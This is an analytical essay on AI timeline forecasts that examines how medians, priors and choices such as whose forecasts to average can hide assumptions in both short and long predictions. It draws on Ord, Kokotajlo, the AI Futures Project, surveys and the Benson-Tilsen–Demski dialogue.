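# Hidden assumptions in short and long AI timeline forecasts

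## What an AI timeline forecast contains and how an assumption can be hidden in it

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone that would matter greatly to the world. Some forecasters ask when AI will outperform experts at nearly every intellectual task, and others ask when it will take over AI research. Many use the broader term transformative AI for AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution. Nothing like this has happened before, so forecasters rely on trends, analogies, surveys and judgement, and their 2026 forecasts range from 2027 to the end of the century.

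Some people argue that because nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, there is a substantial probability that it will arrive in the next ten years. Critics object that this argument assumes short timelines without saying so. Its defenders answer that forecasts of a distant arrival also rest on unstated choices, such as counting calendar years instead of research effort, presuming that current methods lack an essential ingredient, or expecting another AI winter. AI winters are periods when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply, as they did in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. To judge between the two sides, one has to know what a forecast contains and where an assumption can go unnoticed in it.

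### Median, interval and skew

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches a stated milestone, with some probability on "never" or "after 2100" if needed. The median is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the year the cumulative probability passes 10% to the year it passes 90%, leaving a 20% chance that the true date falls outside it. The mode is the single most likely year. The near-term probability is the cumulative probability ten years from now.

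Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, contains a good example of a timeline forecast. It is Daniel Kokotajlo's probability distribution at the time for when AI would be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years, is known for short timelines. His distribution peaked in 2028, but he put only 27% on arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord also divided the distribution by US presidential term, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Kokotajlo therefore put about 76% on arrival by January 2037.

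The curve has a long right tail because arrival cannot come earlier than today but can come very late. An author at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, added in reply to a reader that the tail is also long because computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly the further out one projects. A shortfall that the field could close in one year at the present pace may take several once growth has slowed, so underestimating the difficulty shifts the arrival date by far more years than overestimating it by the same amount.

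The long tail of late dates makes a forecast's median later than its mode, the single most likely year, and readers confuse the two. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project corrects press reports that made this mistake and admits that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The AI 2027 scenario itself contributed to the confusion. One of its authors explained in the discussion thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* that the story ran faster than the team's median but close to most members' modes, which were around 2027–2028.

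A commenter in the same thread pointed out that a writer who builds a scenario by asking at each step what will most likely happen next ends up with a date that is too early even for the mode, the single most likely date. Suppose that two obstacles must be overcome one after the other, and that each will most likely take one year but has a right tail that brings its average to two years (a gamma distribution with shape 2). Adding the most likely durations gives two years, but the most likely total is three.

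Single dates also hide how much two forecasters disagree. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would "most likely" arrive in 2026–2027, and a month later he said a comparable system was almost certain by 2030. His most likely date and Kokotajlo's are a year or two apart. But Amodei's statement leaves almost no probability after 2030, while Kokotajlo in March 2026 still put half of his there.

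A long median does not entail a confident long view, which also claims that arrival within ten years is very unlikely. Ord cites one long median, that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, who puts the full automation of remote work at 2045. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, twelve years out when he wrote, but he gives about a one-in-five chance that it arrives in the first five of those years.

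### Forecasts current in late 2026

Kokotajlo's March curve is already out of date. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its medians for expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and colleagues announced a larger shift in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. As late as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put 50% on its arrival before 2029. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz also found the METR estimate persuasive, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) he put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under".

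Other forecasts combine many people's predictions. Metaculus, a website where volunteers submit and revise predictions, listed dates for two versions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its question page in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of experts in April and May and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. These forecasts use different milestones, so their dates are not directly comparable.

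| Forecaster | Milestone | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | November 2026 | Likely in 2027, if no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
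| Toby Ord, in Forethought | AI able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | March 2026 | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI: AI better than top-tenth professionals at non-physical work | April–May 2026 | Median 2050, conditional on arrival before 2100 |
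| AI Impacts' survey, in Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than humans | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts' survey, in Portfolio | Every occupation is automatable | December 2024 | 50% by 2098 |

The dates in the last two rows are 56 years apart, though both come from the same survey. One would expect them to be close, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people would seem able to do every job. The survey paper describes the reason for the gap as unclear and suggests that differences in definition and question framing may account for part of it.

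It is possible that no respondent had 2042 in mind. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that in the earlier rounds each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fitted a continuous curve to each answer and merged the curves into one, and both steps require judgement. The sample is also limited, with 1,580 usable answers from nearly 20,000 invitations and researchers at the leading AI companies probably under-represented.

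A lower bar for AGI can move the forecast date to the present. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 about a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and 22.3% answered that it already existed. The sample is small, but the result shows how much a forecast can depend on the wording of its milestone.

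The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the panel's median member gave that an 80% chance. If one treats the two medians as the beliefs of a single forecaster, the probability of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and the total passes 50% only after 2050. The opening summary of Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the year 2050 without the condition, although Lee criticises the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* for a similar omission. That report predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody can grade the prediction a year later.

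Forecasts in the press often give even less detail. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. A reader can't tell from those two years how much probability he puts on the 2030s.

### Why ignorance does not fix the starting point

Each of these curves depends on a prior, the probabilities a forecaster holds before considering the specific evidence. Evidence about AI is plentiful but hard to translate into a date, so the prior still has considerable influence on the forecast. Even a forecaster who claims to know nothing needs a prior. The traditional way to choose one is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to cases that one cannot tell apart. This works well for an unfamiliar die, where the six faces are the obvious cases and each gets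 a probability of one sixth.

The principle of indifference works badly when the unknown is a continuous quantity. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated the problem in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) with a factory that makes cubes. If all we know is that the cubes have sides of up to one metre, how probable is it that the next cube has a side under half a metre?

If a cube's side can be any length up to one metre, spreading belief evenly over length gives a probability of 1/2 that the side is under half a metre. But we know equally little about the area of a face, which can be anything up to one square metre. The side is under half a metre exactly when the face is under a quarter of a square metre, so spreading belief evenly over area gives 1/4. The volume can be anything up to one cubic metre, and a cube with a side under half a metre has a volume under an eighth of a cubic metre, so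 spreading belief evenly over volume gives 1/8.

These three probabilities for one event all come from the same professed ignorance. They conflict because an even spread over one quantity is an uneven spread over another. Someone who spreads probability evenly over volume is treating a side close to one metre as four times as probable as a side close to half a metre. (If *s* is the side, the probability density is 3*s*², which is 3 at one metre and 0.75 at half a metre.) That is a substantive opinion about cubes, and a person could hold it without noticing.

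A defender of the principle can reply that one of the quantities is the natural one. That may be right, but choosing it requires a belief about how the factory works, and that belief doesn't follow from ignorance. If the machine operator sets the length of the side by spinning a dial, length is the right quantity, whereas if a random amount of molten metal goes into each mould, volume is.

AI forecasters face the same choice of what to spread probability evenly over, but their options are calendar years, research effort and computing power instead of length, area and volume. They also have no upper limit like the factory's. An even spread over the years 2027 to 2100 puts about 14% on the first ten years, while an even spread from 2027 to 2500 puts about 2% there. A forecaster who says "I have no idea when" hasn't specified which spread they mean.

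### The marks of a smuggled assumption

Every forecast needs assumptions, so finding one is not a criticism. The complaint that a forecaster has smuggled in an assumption applies when the forecaster has not stated it, informed people dispute it, and the conclusion depends heavily on it.

All of these conditions must hold at once. Forecasters rarely mention that they expect no asteroid to strike in the next decade, and nobody minds, because hardly anyone disagrees. A disputed premise may also have little effect on a forecast. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated when an automated coder would arrive (AI for which a company would rather give up its human software engineers than give up AI for coding). It extrapolated three different measures: the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. People can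 disagree about which is the best guide, but all three gave similar dates, so the choice among them mattered little to the forecast. The agreement is weaker evidence that the date is right, because the forecasters chose many of the parameters by judgement and allow that they may have leaned towards their existing views. The shape of the task-length trend can matter much more. The group says that people disagree strongly about how far the trend will outpace an exponential, and that this disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions.

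This suggests testing how much a forecast depends on a premise by replacing the premise with a serious alternative, keeping everything else the same, and seeing how far the near-term probability moves. In the cube factory, switching from length to volume cuts the probability to a quarter of its original value.

A forecast can depend on a disputed premise without hiding it. Epoch AI's *how well did forecasters predict 2025 ai progress* attributes much of the disagreement between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Erdil to whether benchmark scores are a meaningful measure of progress towards human-level AI. Two people can expect the same scores next year and still differ by decades on when human-level AI will arrive. The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the premise that the scores are a meaningful measure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he calculates that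 estimates built on benchmarks credit AI with tasks 33 times as long as those it reliably completes inside OpenAI. The premise may well be false, but its supporters and critics argue about it openly, and a reader who rejects it can tell which forecasts to trust less.

The AI Futures Project also left an assumption undeclared in its forecasts. Until August 2026, it was unclear whether the group's dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown, such as a government restraining development. The supplementary materials implied that they did, but the group admitted that its members had not thought much about the question and that some were assuming the opposite. It then made each date from that point on conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Readers who think a slowdown is likely can now push the dates back, which they could not have done with confidence before. The November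 forecast explicitly states a similar condition.

An assumption that forecasters state openly can still be lost when others repeat the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute stated its condition about 2100, but people who repeated its number left the condition out. Whether an assumption is hidden therefore depends partly on where a reader encounters the forecast. Forecasters can also hide an assumption without meaning to. The AI Futures forecasters published their parameters, code and changes of mind, but took more than a year after *AI 2027* to make clear which question their dates answered.

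## The charge that broad uncertainty already assumes short timelines

People who argue from uncertainty often start by answering a complacent opponent. In the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander describes an opponent who reasons that AI will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it. Alexander answers that when you have no idea when something will happen, "sometimes the answer turns out to be" soon. This shows that an early arrival is possible, but the broad-uncertainty argument requires it to have a substantial probability, and people who make the argument have very different probabilities in mind.

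*The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the most modest version of the argument, that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A contributor to the forum LessWrong, answering a question about the best arguments for very short timelines, went further and derived a "significant chance" of AGI in two to five years from the lack of good estimates. The contributor argued that we know roughly where AI is and how fast it is moving, but not how far it has to go, because nobody has a detailed working model of what AGI requires.

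Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues more carefully, from two premises. The first is that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be justified in giving a narrow range of dates. They come from different fields and bring different evidence, and a forecaster who trusts only their own view must assume that their peers rarely see things more clearly, when in fact that happens half the time. The second is that most of these people have wide distributions themselves. In Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading forecasts, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Ord concludes that everyone should hold a broad distribution.

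Ord's own forecast, with a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years and a median of 2038, is hardly short. He uses it to defend slow projects. A book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value, and he suspects that people working on AI risk neglect this kind of work. But interpolating between his two figures gives a near-term probability of roughly 40%, which is still high. Critics can accept that Ord isn't trying to promote short timelines and still ask how he justifies the 40%.

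Critics doubt that this uncertainty comes from ignorance. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written dialogue with fellow AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas. A computer doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't by default a bridge, and he sees no strong evidence that researchers already have most of them. He concludes that we should be fairly uninformed about when general intelligence will arrive, and that an uninformed stance implies "smeared out, aka “long”, timelines".

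On this view, anyone who derives a high near-term probability from uncertainty has already chosen whose forecasts to average and what shape to give the probability curve. They may also be assuming that AI will arrive unless something visible stops it, or that only one ingredient is missing.

### Whose forecasts to average

Ord's appeal to peers depends on who the peers are. Demski, for example, says in the dialogue that his median for superintelligence is decades away if he has been talking to Benson-Tilsen, and only a few years away if he has been talking to Daniel Kokotajlo.

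An average of forecasts depends on how many forecasters hold each view. Suppose that some forecasters put 75% on arrival within ten years and the rest put 5%. If the two groups are equally large, the average is 40%. If only one forecaster in ten belongs to the first group, the average is 12%, which is more than two thirds lower even though no forecaster has changed their mind.

Some evidence suggests that people who publish forecasts lean towards early dates. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* finds that, in an old collection of published predictions, people working on AGI were about two decades more optimistic than other AI researchers. This could be because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, or because people who work on it know more, and AI Impacts concedes that the data cannot easily separate the two explanations. Its *Publication biases toward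 shorter predictions* adds that people are more likely to announce beliefs they think others don't share. That tendency favours very late dates as well as very early ones, so it would make the published range look wider than the range of actual opinion.

Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, points out that around three quarters of AI experts doubt that scaling up large language models will lead to AGI. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post on the same side of the debate, notes that if 76% of experts call something unlikely, most of them may still give it a 10% chance. The survey question was also about a method rather than a date, so it can't support Bouchard's belief that there is essentially no chance of AGI within seven years.

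Ord's pool is also wider than the critics suggest. It includes Ege Erdil, whose median is long, and surveys of thousands of researchers who had presented at the leading AI conferences. The combined forecasts from those surveys had 80% intervals running from years to centuries.

Some critics reject the averaging altogether. In the discussion below *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the commenter fergusq says that we should evaluate experts' arguments, not the experts, and that AI companies would claim AGI was close whatever they believed. Another commenter replies that we can misjudge an argument, so a credible person's disagreement should change our probability a little even when their argument doesn't persuade us. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how much the probability should change, or whether AGI forecasters are experts in the way that climate scientists are. A third commenter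 thinks they aren't, partly because someone who gave AGI a 2% chance this decade could still claim to have been right if it never came.

The reply that even sceptics now expect AGI fairly soon is somewhat persuasive. According to the same discussion, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, two well-known sceptics, often suggest about twenty years. If the yearly chance of arrival, given that AGI hasn't arrived yet, stays constant, a median of twenty years implies a 29% chance of arrival within ten. But a constant yearly chance is already an assumption about how the probability is spread over time.

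### The shape of the curve

Ord compares three forecasts from 2023 of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra. Their medians were far apart, but all three curves had an early peak followed by a long tail, with the same shape stretched by different amounts. Ord thinks everyone's distribution should look roughly like this.

A wide range of dates doesn't by itself produce an early peak. Suppose the LessWrong contributor's traveller, who knows the speed but not the distance, expects the journey to take between 1 and 100 years. Spreading probability evenly over the years puts 9% on the first ten years and 3% on the stretch from year two to year five. But if the traveller is unsure even of the order of magnitude, 1 to 10 years may seem as likely as 10 to 100, in which case the first ten years get 50% and years two to five get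 20%. In both cases, the traveller would claim to have no idea when in that range they would arrive. The contributor's "significant chance" follows only from the second spread.

Critics often assume the even spread without defending it either. Commenting on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* on 9 January 2026, fergusq gave each decade in which superintelligence could arrive a probability of "way less than 1%". If that holds for every decade, the total takes more than five centuries to reach 50%. That is a very confident forecast to draw from a starting point that is meant to be chosen before considering the evidence.

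The post's writer answers that superintelligence is more likely in a decade when AI progress has surprised almost everyone and some experts think superintelligence could come soon, and less likely before any such signs or centuries after them. Fergusq's counterexample is Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 warned against exaggerated ideas about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer. The field was moving fast at the time, yet the first general-purpose electronic computer, ENIAC, came a century later. The writer accepts the example but argues that Lovelace should still have thought rapid progress more likely in her own time than in an arbitrary decade, even if a hurdle was about 99% likely.

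This exchange supports the 1% version of the argument fairly well. Another commenter starts with a 25% chance of AGI this century, spreads it evenly to get 2.5% per decade, then cuts that fivefold to be cautious, which leaves 0.5% for the next decade. A lower estimate would require being very sure of some claim. Raising the estimate to Ord's 40% requires evidence about AI itself, or trust in forecasters who say they have it, in addition to the observation that AI is in an unusual decade.

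Demski does give a reason for an early peak. Benson-Tilsen asked him why he concentrated his probability in the next few years instead of spreading it over every possible amount of further work. Demski replied that the computing power used for the largest training runs was growing about 3.55-fold a year and couldn't keep doing so past 2030, when the money would run out. If AI is more likely to arrive while its inputs are growing fast, its yearly chance of arriving should drop once that growth slows. A failure to reach superintelligence by then would also be some evidence against current methods.

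He then conceded that if the only change before July 2030 were larger training runs, he would give superintelligence no more than a 10% chance by that year. Most of his early peak therefore comes from an expectation, which Benson-Tilsen disputes, that researchers will also find the new ideas they need in time.

### "No blockers" and "we just need X"

Benson-Tilsen had met that expectation before. In his experience, many people feel that researchers have removed certain obstacles that used to stand between AI systems and AGI, so AGI could come at any time. This would make sense if they had a design for AGI and were waiting for a missing part, but people with this "no blockers" intuition usually have no design and don't think they need one. Benson-Tilsen answers that the absence of obstacles isn't enough to make a bridge hold weight, because somebody has to work out how to build one that does.

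Some things do work unless something stops them. Kokotajlo's example is animal breeding, which succeeds although breeders understand very little of the biology. Benson-Tilsen replies that breeders select among animals that evolution has already optimised. If AI developers were breeding variants of emulated human brains, he would expect AGI much sooner, but they are training networks from scratch. An engineer designing a familiar device can likewise assume that a plan will work unless it has a visible flaw, because previous designs have already solved most of the problems. Nobody has built an AGI before, so its developers have no such solutions to build on.

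A stronger version of the intuition relies on the number of people trying. With so many researchers at work, either something very serious is in the way or one of them will succeed. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is partly true, but that people misuse it to argue that no more understanding is needed because, if it were, somebody would supply it. That treats future discoveries as if researchers had already made them. The number of researchers is a reason to expect the discoveries eventually, but we can't infer from it whether they will take three years or thirty.

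The claim "we just need X" is more specific. X might be memory, continual learning, or AI systems doing AI research. One of Benson-Tilsen's examples is self-play, in which a system learns by competing against copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did to master chess and Go. Self-play generates unlimited data, but Benson-Tilsen disputes that this removes the last limit on learning, because a successful instance of an idea is rarely its most powerful form. The competition that drove evolution and the play through which children learn have a far richer structure than a board game against a copy. When a paper reports some version of X, people can mistake it for the general version they had imagined and move from "we just need X" to "no blockers".

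Demski answers that AI developers don't need to know every missing piece beforehand. A participant in an earlier live discussion had compared the search for AGI to whack-a-mole, in which a new shortcoming appears whenever researchers fix an old one. Demski accepts the comparison but points out that capability researchers get unlimited retries. They also don't have to fix every shortcoming themselves, because AI systems can help find the rest if they become good enough at programming and research.

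The recent record gives Demski some support. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained on human judgements of answers as well as on text. Reasoning models, which learn from problems whose answers a computer can check, followed in September 2024. Each change let models go beyond what they could learn from human writing alone. But two changes in two years don't show how many more AGI requires, and Demski expected only one or two more of this size before AI assistants began to speed up research substantially.

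### What the short case leaves unsaid

Benson-Tilsen tried to write out the reasoning of people who are confident that AGI is near. In his version, they argue that AI systems are succeeding at many new tasks, and that although these systems may still do much worse at truly novel ones, current research will soon produce systems that succeed at those too. This conclusion needs another assumption, which he thinks is usually that success has been spreading to more and more novel tasks and will continue to do so. He asked Demski what justified that assumption.

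Demski had first argued that GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, that GPT-4 performed roughly like an undergraduate in 2023, and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that these models learn from human writing, so one would expect them to stall at that level. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

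Demski also argued in his defence that models are already slightly creative. When researchers trained one only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, it could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thought the model had merely attached a label to a concept it already had, whereas children form the concept of a chair before they learn the word. Demski suspected him of redefining "creativity" to exclude whatever AI had managed so far. They never agreed on a test that would settle the question.

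They also disagreed about the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. Some entries reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Benson-Tilsen took this to mean only that they did much worse than current systems. Demski thought it mattered because he had previously considered even this impossible, believing that such models could learn only by memorising enormous numbers of cases. The result is good evidence against that belief, but much weaker evidence that models trained on a human-sized amount of text will match current ones, which would require the same methods to keep working at a far larger scale.

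Finally, Demski argued that AI might not need to be creative. If it took over the laborious parts of research, human researchers could try out new ideas faster. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would help but doubted that it would more than double the pace, because the ideas he has in mind come to most researchers once in a lifetime, if at all. Demski answered that AI research has always had more ideas than people to implement them, so easier programming could let researchers try a great many at once.

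By the end, Demski had lowered his probability of superintelligence by 2030 from about 50% to about 30%. Benson-Tilsen still wanted to know why a little creativity now should mean more in two years. But he had also said that he would have disagreed with a forecast of 15% without finding it especially strange. Ord's forecast of one in five within five years is close to that, though it is for a different milestone. The comparison suggests that Benson-Tilsen's complaint about a hidden premise applies much more to confident short forecasts than to Ord's broad one.

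### Which choices are smuggled

The "no blockers" intuition is a smuggled assumption in confident short forecasts. Their conclusion depends on it, but it is disputed, and Benson-Tilsen had to reconstruct it from people's conversation. Ord doesn't rely on it. "We just need X" is equally disputed and can matter as much, but people who say it state the premise openly, so a listener can reject it.

The choice of forecasters has a large effect, and people dispute it. But Ord says whose forecasts he uses, so a reader who thinks he gives too much weight to insiders can adjust the average. The choice becomes a hidden assumption when someone reports only that "experts disagree" without saying which ones.

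The critics' strongest argument is about the shape of the probability curve. The LessWrong contributor argues that because estimates are poor, there is a significant chance of arrival in two to five years, but doesn't say how the probability is spread. That choice can change the answer from 3% to 20%. Ord publishes his curve, but his main support for an early peak is that other forecasters draw one too. He gives anyone who doubts their reasons little reason to accept his 40%.

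## The reply that long timelines also rest on hidden choices

Ord's 40% for the next ten years depends on choices that a sceptical reader may reject. Someone who gives the same decade 1% has also chosen whose forecasts to trust and how to spread probability over the years. Defenders of the broad-uncertainty argument make this point in several ways, which would prove different things. The simplest reply is that critics make hidden assumptions too. Some defenders claim that no forecast is free of assumptions. Others argue that a low near-term probability is itself a claim, so anyone who gives one must support it.

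### What the retort and the parity claim prove

The reply is often accurate, as fergusq's undefended even spread showed. But showing that long timelines rest on undefended choices doesn't justify the choices behind short ones. If neither fergusq nor the LessWrong contributor has justified a spread, a reader has no reason to accept either number.

Refuting a long forecast doesn't establish a short one either. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky concedes this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of invented dialogues. In them, a character with his first name attacks forecasts that estimate the computing power AI needs from the human brain or from evolution. One target is a 2020 report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose median forecast was 2050. The Yudkowsky character says that the method gives almost no information about the date and also that 2050 is too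 late. The Open Philanthropy character objects that he can't claim both, because if the estimate is uninformative, he can't know from it that the date is too late. The Yudkowsky character replies that his earlier date comes from his own model of AI, not from the report, which means that date needs its own evidence.

The parity claim is also correct. Anyone who assigns a probability to the next cube from van Fraassen's factory has to treat length, area or volume as basic, and any AI forecast requires a similar choice. This answers a critic who objects only that a short forecast contains an assumption, but not one who objects that the forecaster hid the assumption or that the assumption is poor.

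Humbali, another character in Yudkowsky's dialogues, shows the mistake of giving every possible assumption the same probability. He suggests that the brain may be about as efficient as an intelligent machine can be, so that a computer would have to simulate every neurotransmitter molecule. Another character worries that estimates of the brain's computing power may understate the role of slow chemical changes inside neurons. Humbali finds the two ideas equally plausible because he can't refute either. The Yudkowsky character accepts that the chemical changes might matter, since neuroscience sometimes produces surprises of that kind. He rejects Humbali's suggestion, partly because he estimates that the brain's signalling uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires.

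Pointing out that both sides make hidden choices is more useful in arguments over labels. In one online discussion, a forecaster with a fairly early median argued that if other people could call that view "short", it was fair to call a median more than twenty years away "long", since both words compare a forecast with some date assumed to be normal. The other participant objected that the largest public investigation had put the median about 35 years away, that surveys of researchers had put it later still, and that almost nobody had published a solid defence of the earlier dates. They agreed to drop both words and give numbers. This removed the hidden assumption about what counts as a normal forecast, but it did not settle whose evidence was better.

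### Humility as an argument for any date

People often present a low near-term probability as modesty. On Astral Codex Ten in 2023, Scott Alexander used the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that AI will be fine because nobody can predict it. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written about the risks of AI, but he says that people had reasoned the same way about timelines for years, concluding that AI won't come soon because nobody knows when it will come.

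Not knowing the date is not evidence for either "soon" or "not soon". A defender can therefore fairly accuse a critic of the fallacy and then make the same mistake in the opposite direction, as the LessWrong contributor nearly did. The accusation also doesn't apply to critics who have other reasons to expect a late date, such as Benson-Tilsen, who thinks researchers still lack several algorithmic ideas.

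The character Chris Humbali is there to make this kind of appeal to modesty. He first appears in 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec projected human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec had studied the retina and concluded that a brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010, and they reached it in 2008. The Yudkowsky character objects that the date of AI also depends on how fast researchers learn to build it and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge, neither of which anyone could graph. Humbali replies that Moravec has at least supplied a base rate. He says that anyone unsure of their own model should therefore hold a wide distribution centred on 2010, and that it would be arrogant to refuse.

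But a wide interval around 2010 is still centred on Moravec's estimate. Centring it there assumes that the estimate is about as likely to be too early as too late, which also needs an argument. In the 2006 dialogue, Humbali admits that Moravec estimated the wrong quantity. Somebody has now calculated that evolution used about 10^43 operations to produce the human brain, which would put AI far in the future. Humbali adopts this number as his new base rate and proposes widening the interval around it.

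By 2020 Humbali is arguing for a later date from uncertainty alone. The Yudkowsky character seems to expect AGI well before 2050, so he must put more probability on each of the coming years than Open Philanthropy does. Humbali points out that the Yudkowsky character's distribution therefore has lower entropy, a measure of uncertainty that rises as probability spreads out. He concludes that anyone who admits they might be wrong should move towards higher entropy, and so towards a later median.

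The reply is to push the median much further out. Suppose someone reasons that our species has gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, and concludes that it will probably take about another 50,000. This distribution has far higher entropy than Humbali's. But it also implies roughly 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next 1,000 years, which Humbali admits he would call overconfident. (With a constant yearly chance, the probability of arrival is 1.4% over the next thousand years and about one in 7,000 over the next ten.) Spreading probability over distant years leaves less for the near ones, so a forecaster can become less certain about the date and more certain that it isn't soon.

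We can't use entropy to choose between the two spreads, because which one has the higher entropy depends on the units. For the traveller who expects a journey of between 1 and 100 years, the even spread over years has the higher entropy if we measure time in years, but the spread that favours the early years has the higher entropy if we measure it in orders of magnitude.

Humbali then decides that his own forecast, with a median thirty years away, is about as uncertain as a forecast can be. He considers a wider forecast overconfident because it would imply that AGI probably won't come within thirty years, and a narrower one overconfident because it would imply that AGI probably will. But someone with a median of five years, or of three hundred, could defend that forecast with the same argument.

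Yudkowsky's dialogue is a good answer to "we are uncertain, so it will be later", but it gives little support to his own early dates. He declines to state a median, partly because he fears that any number he put into words would be worse than his intuition, though he concedes that his behaviour suggests a median well before 2050. Readers can't test a forecast that he hasn't stated. He does move his dates somewhat later because events have tended to happen more slowly than he expected. That kind of doubt can shift a median because it comes with evidence about the direction of the error.

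### An exchange about "extremely unlikely"

In October 2025 Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%. The estimate is this low partly because Bouchard's definition of AGI is demanding. It requires AI to match people in reliability, adaptability and creativity, and to learn from as few examples as they do. A commenter, NunoSempere, objected that AI could automate all human labour while learning less efficiently than people. But Bouchard states the definition openly, so readers can see that the estimate doesn't apply to a less demanding one.

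Bouchard spends most of the post arguing that large language models won't lead to AGI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, already agreed with that and skipped most of it. He objected to a few sentences near the end about what might replace these models, where Bouchard writes that we don't know what the next AI paradigm will be or how long it will take to discover. Even if someone discovered it soon, Bouchard thinks it extremely unlikely that they could turn it into a working AGI within seven years.

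Byrnes asked how a similar prediction would have sounded in 2018. Someone might have said that an approach known from a paper or two would, within seven years, attract hundreds of billions of dollars, be the subject of 40,000 papers, and produce AI systems that could pass doctoral qualifying exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes thought Bouchard would have called this extremely unlikely too, yet it happened with large language models. He added that the next paradigm might develop even faster, since researchers now have much more computing power and better software. Another commenter, titotal, doubted that tools made for today's methods would carry over to different ones. Byrnes replied that only some would, but that those would still save time.

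Bouchard answered with a dilemma. If language models lead to AGI, they have already taken seven years without reaching it, and people who expect it soon mostly allow another two to seven, for a total of nine to fourteen. If they don't, their history shows that a lot can happen in seven years, but not that seven years is enough to reach AGI.

Byrnes said that this defended a much weaker claim than the one in the post. He agreed that a new paradigm might well take more than seven years, and said that even he might not be more than 90% confident that it would take less. But the post requires the chance of success within seven years to be very low, say under 10%. Byrnes argued that if Bouchard's position was that "nobody can possibly know how long it will take", that was no reason to believe the chance was so low. Bouchard called this "a reasonable complaint" and said that his judgement was an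 intuition from watching AI progress.

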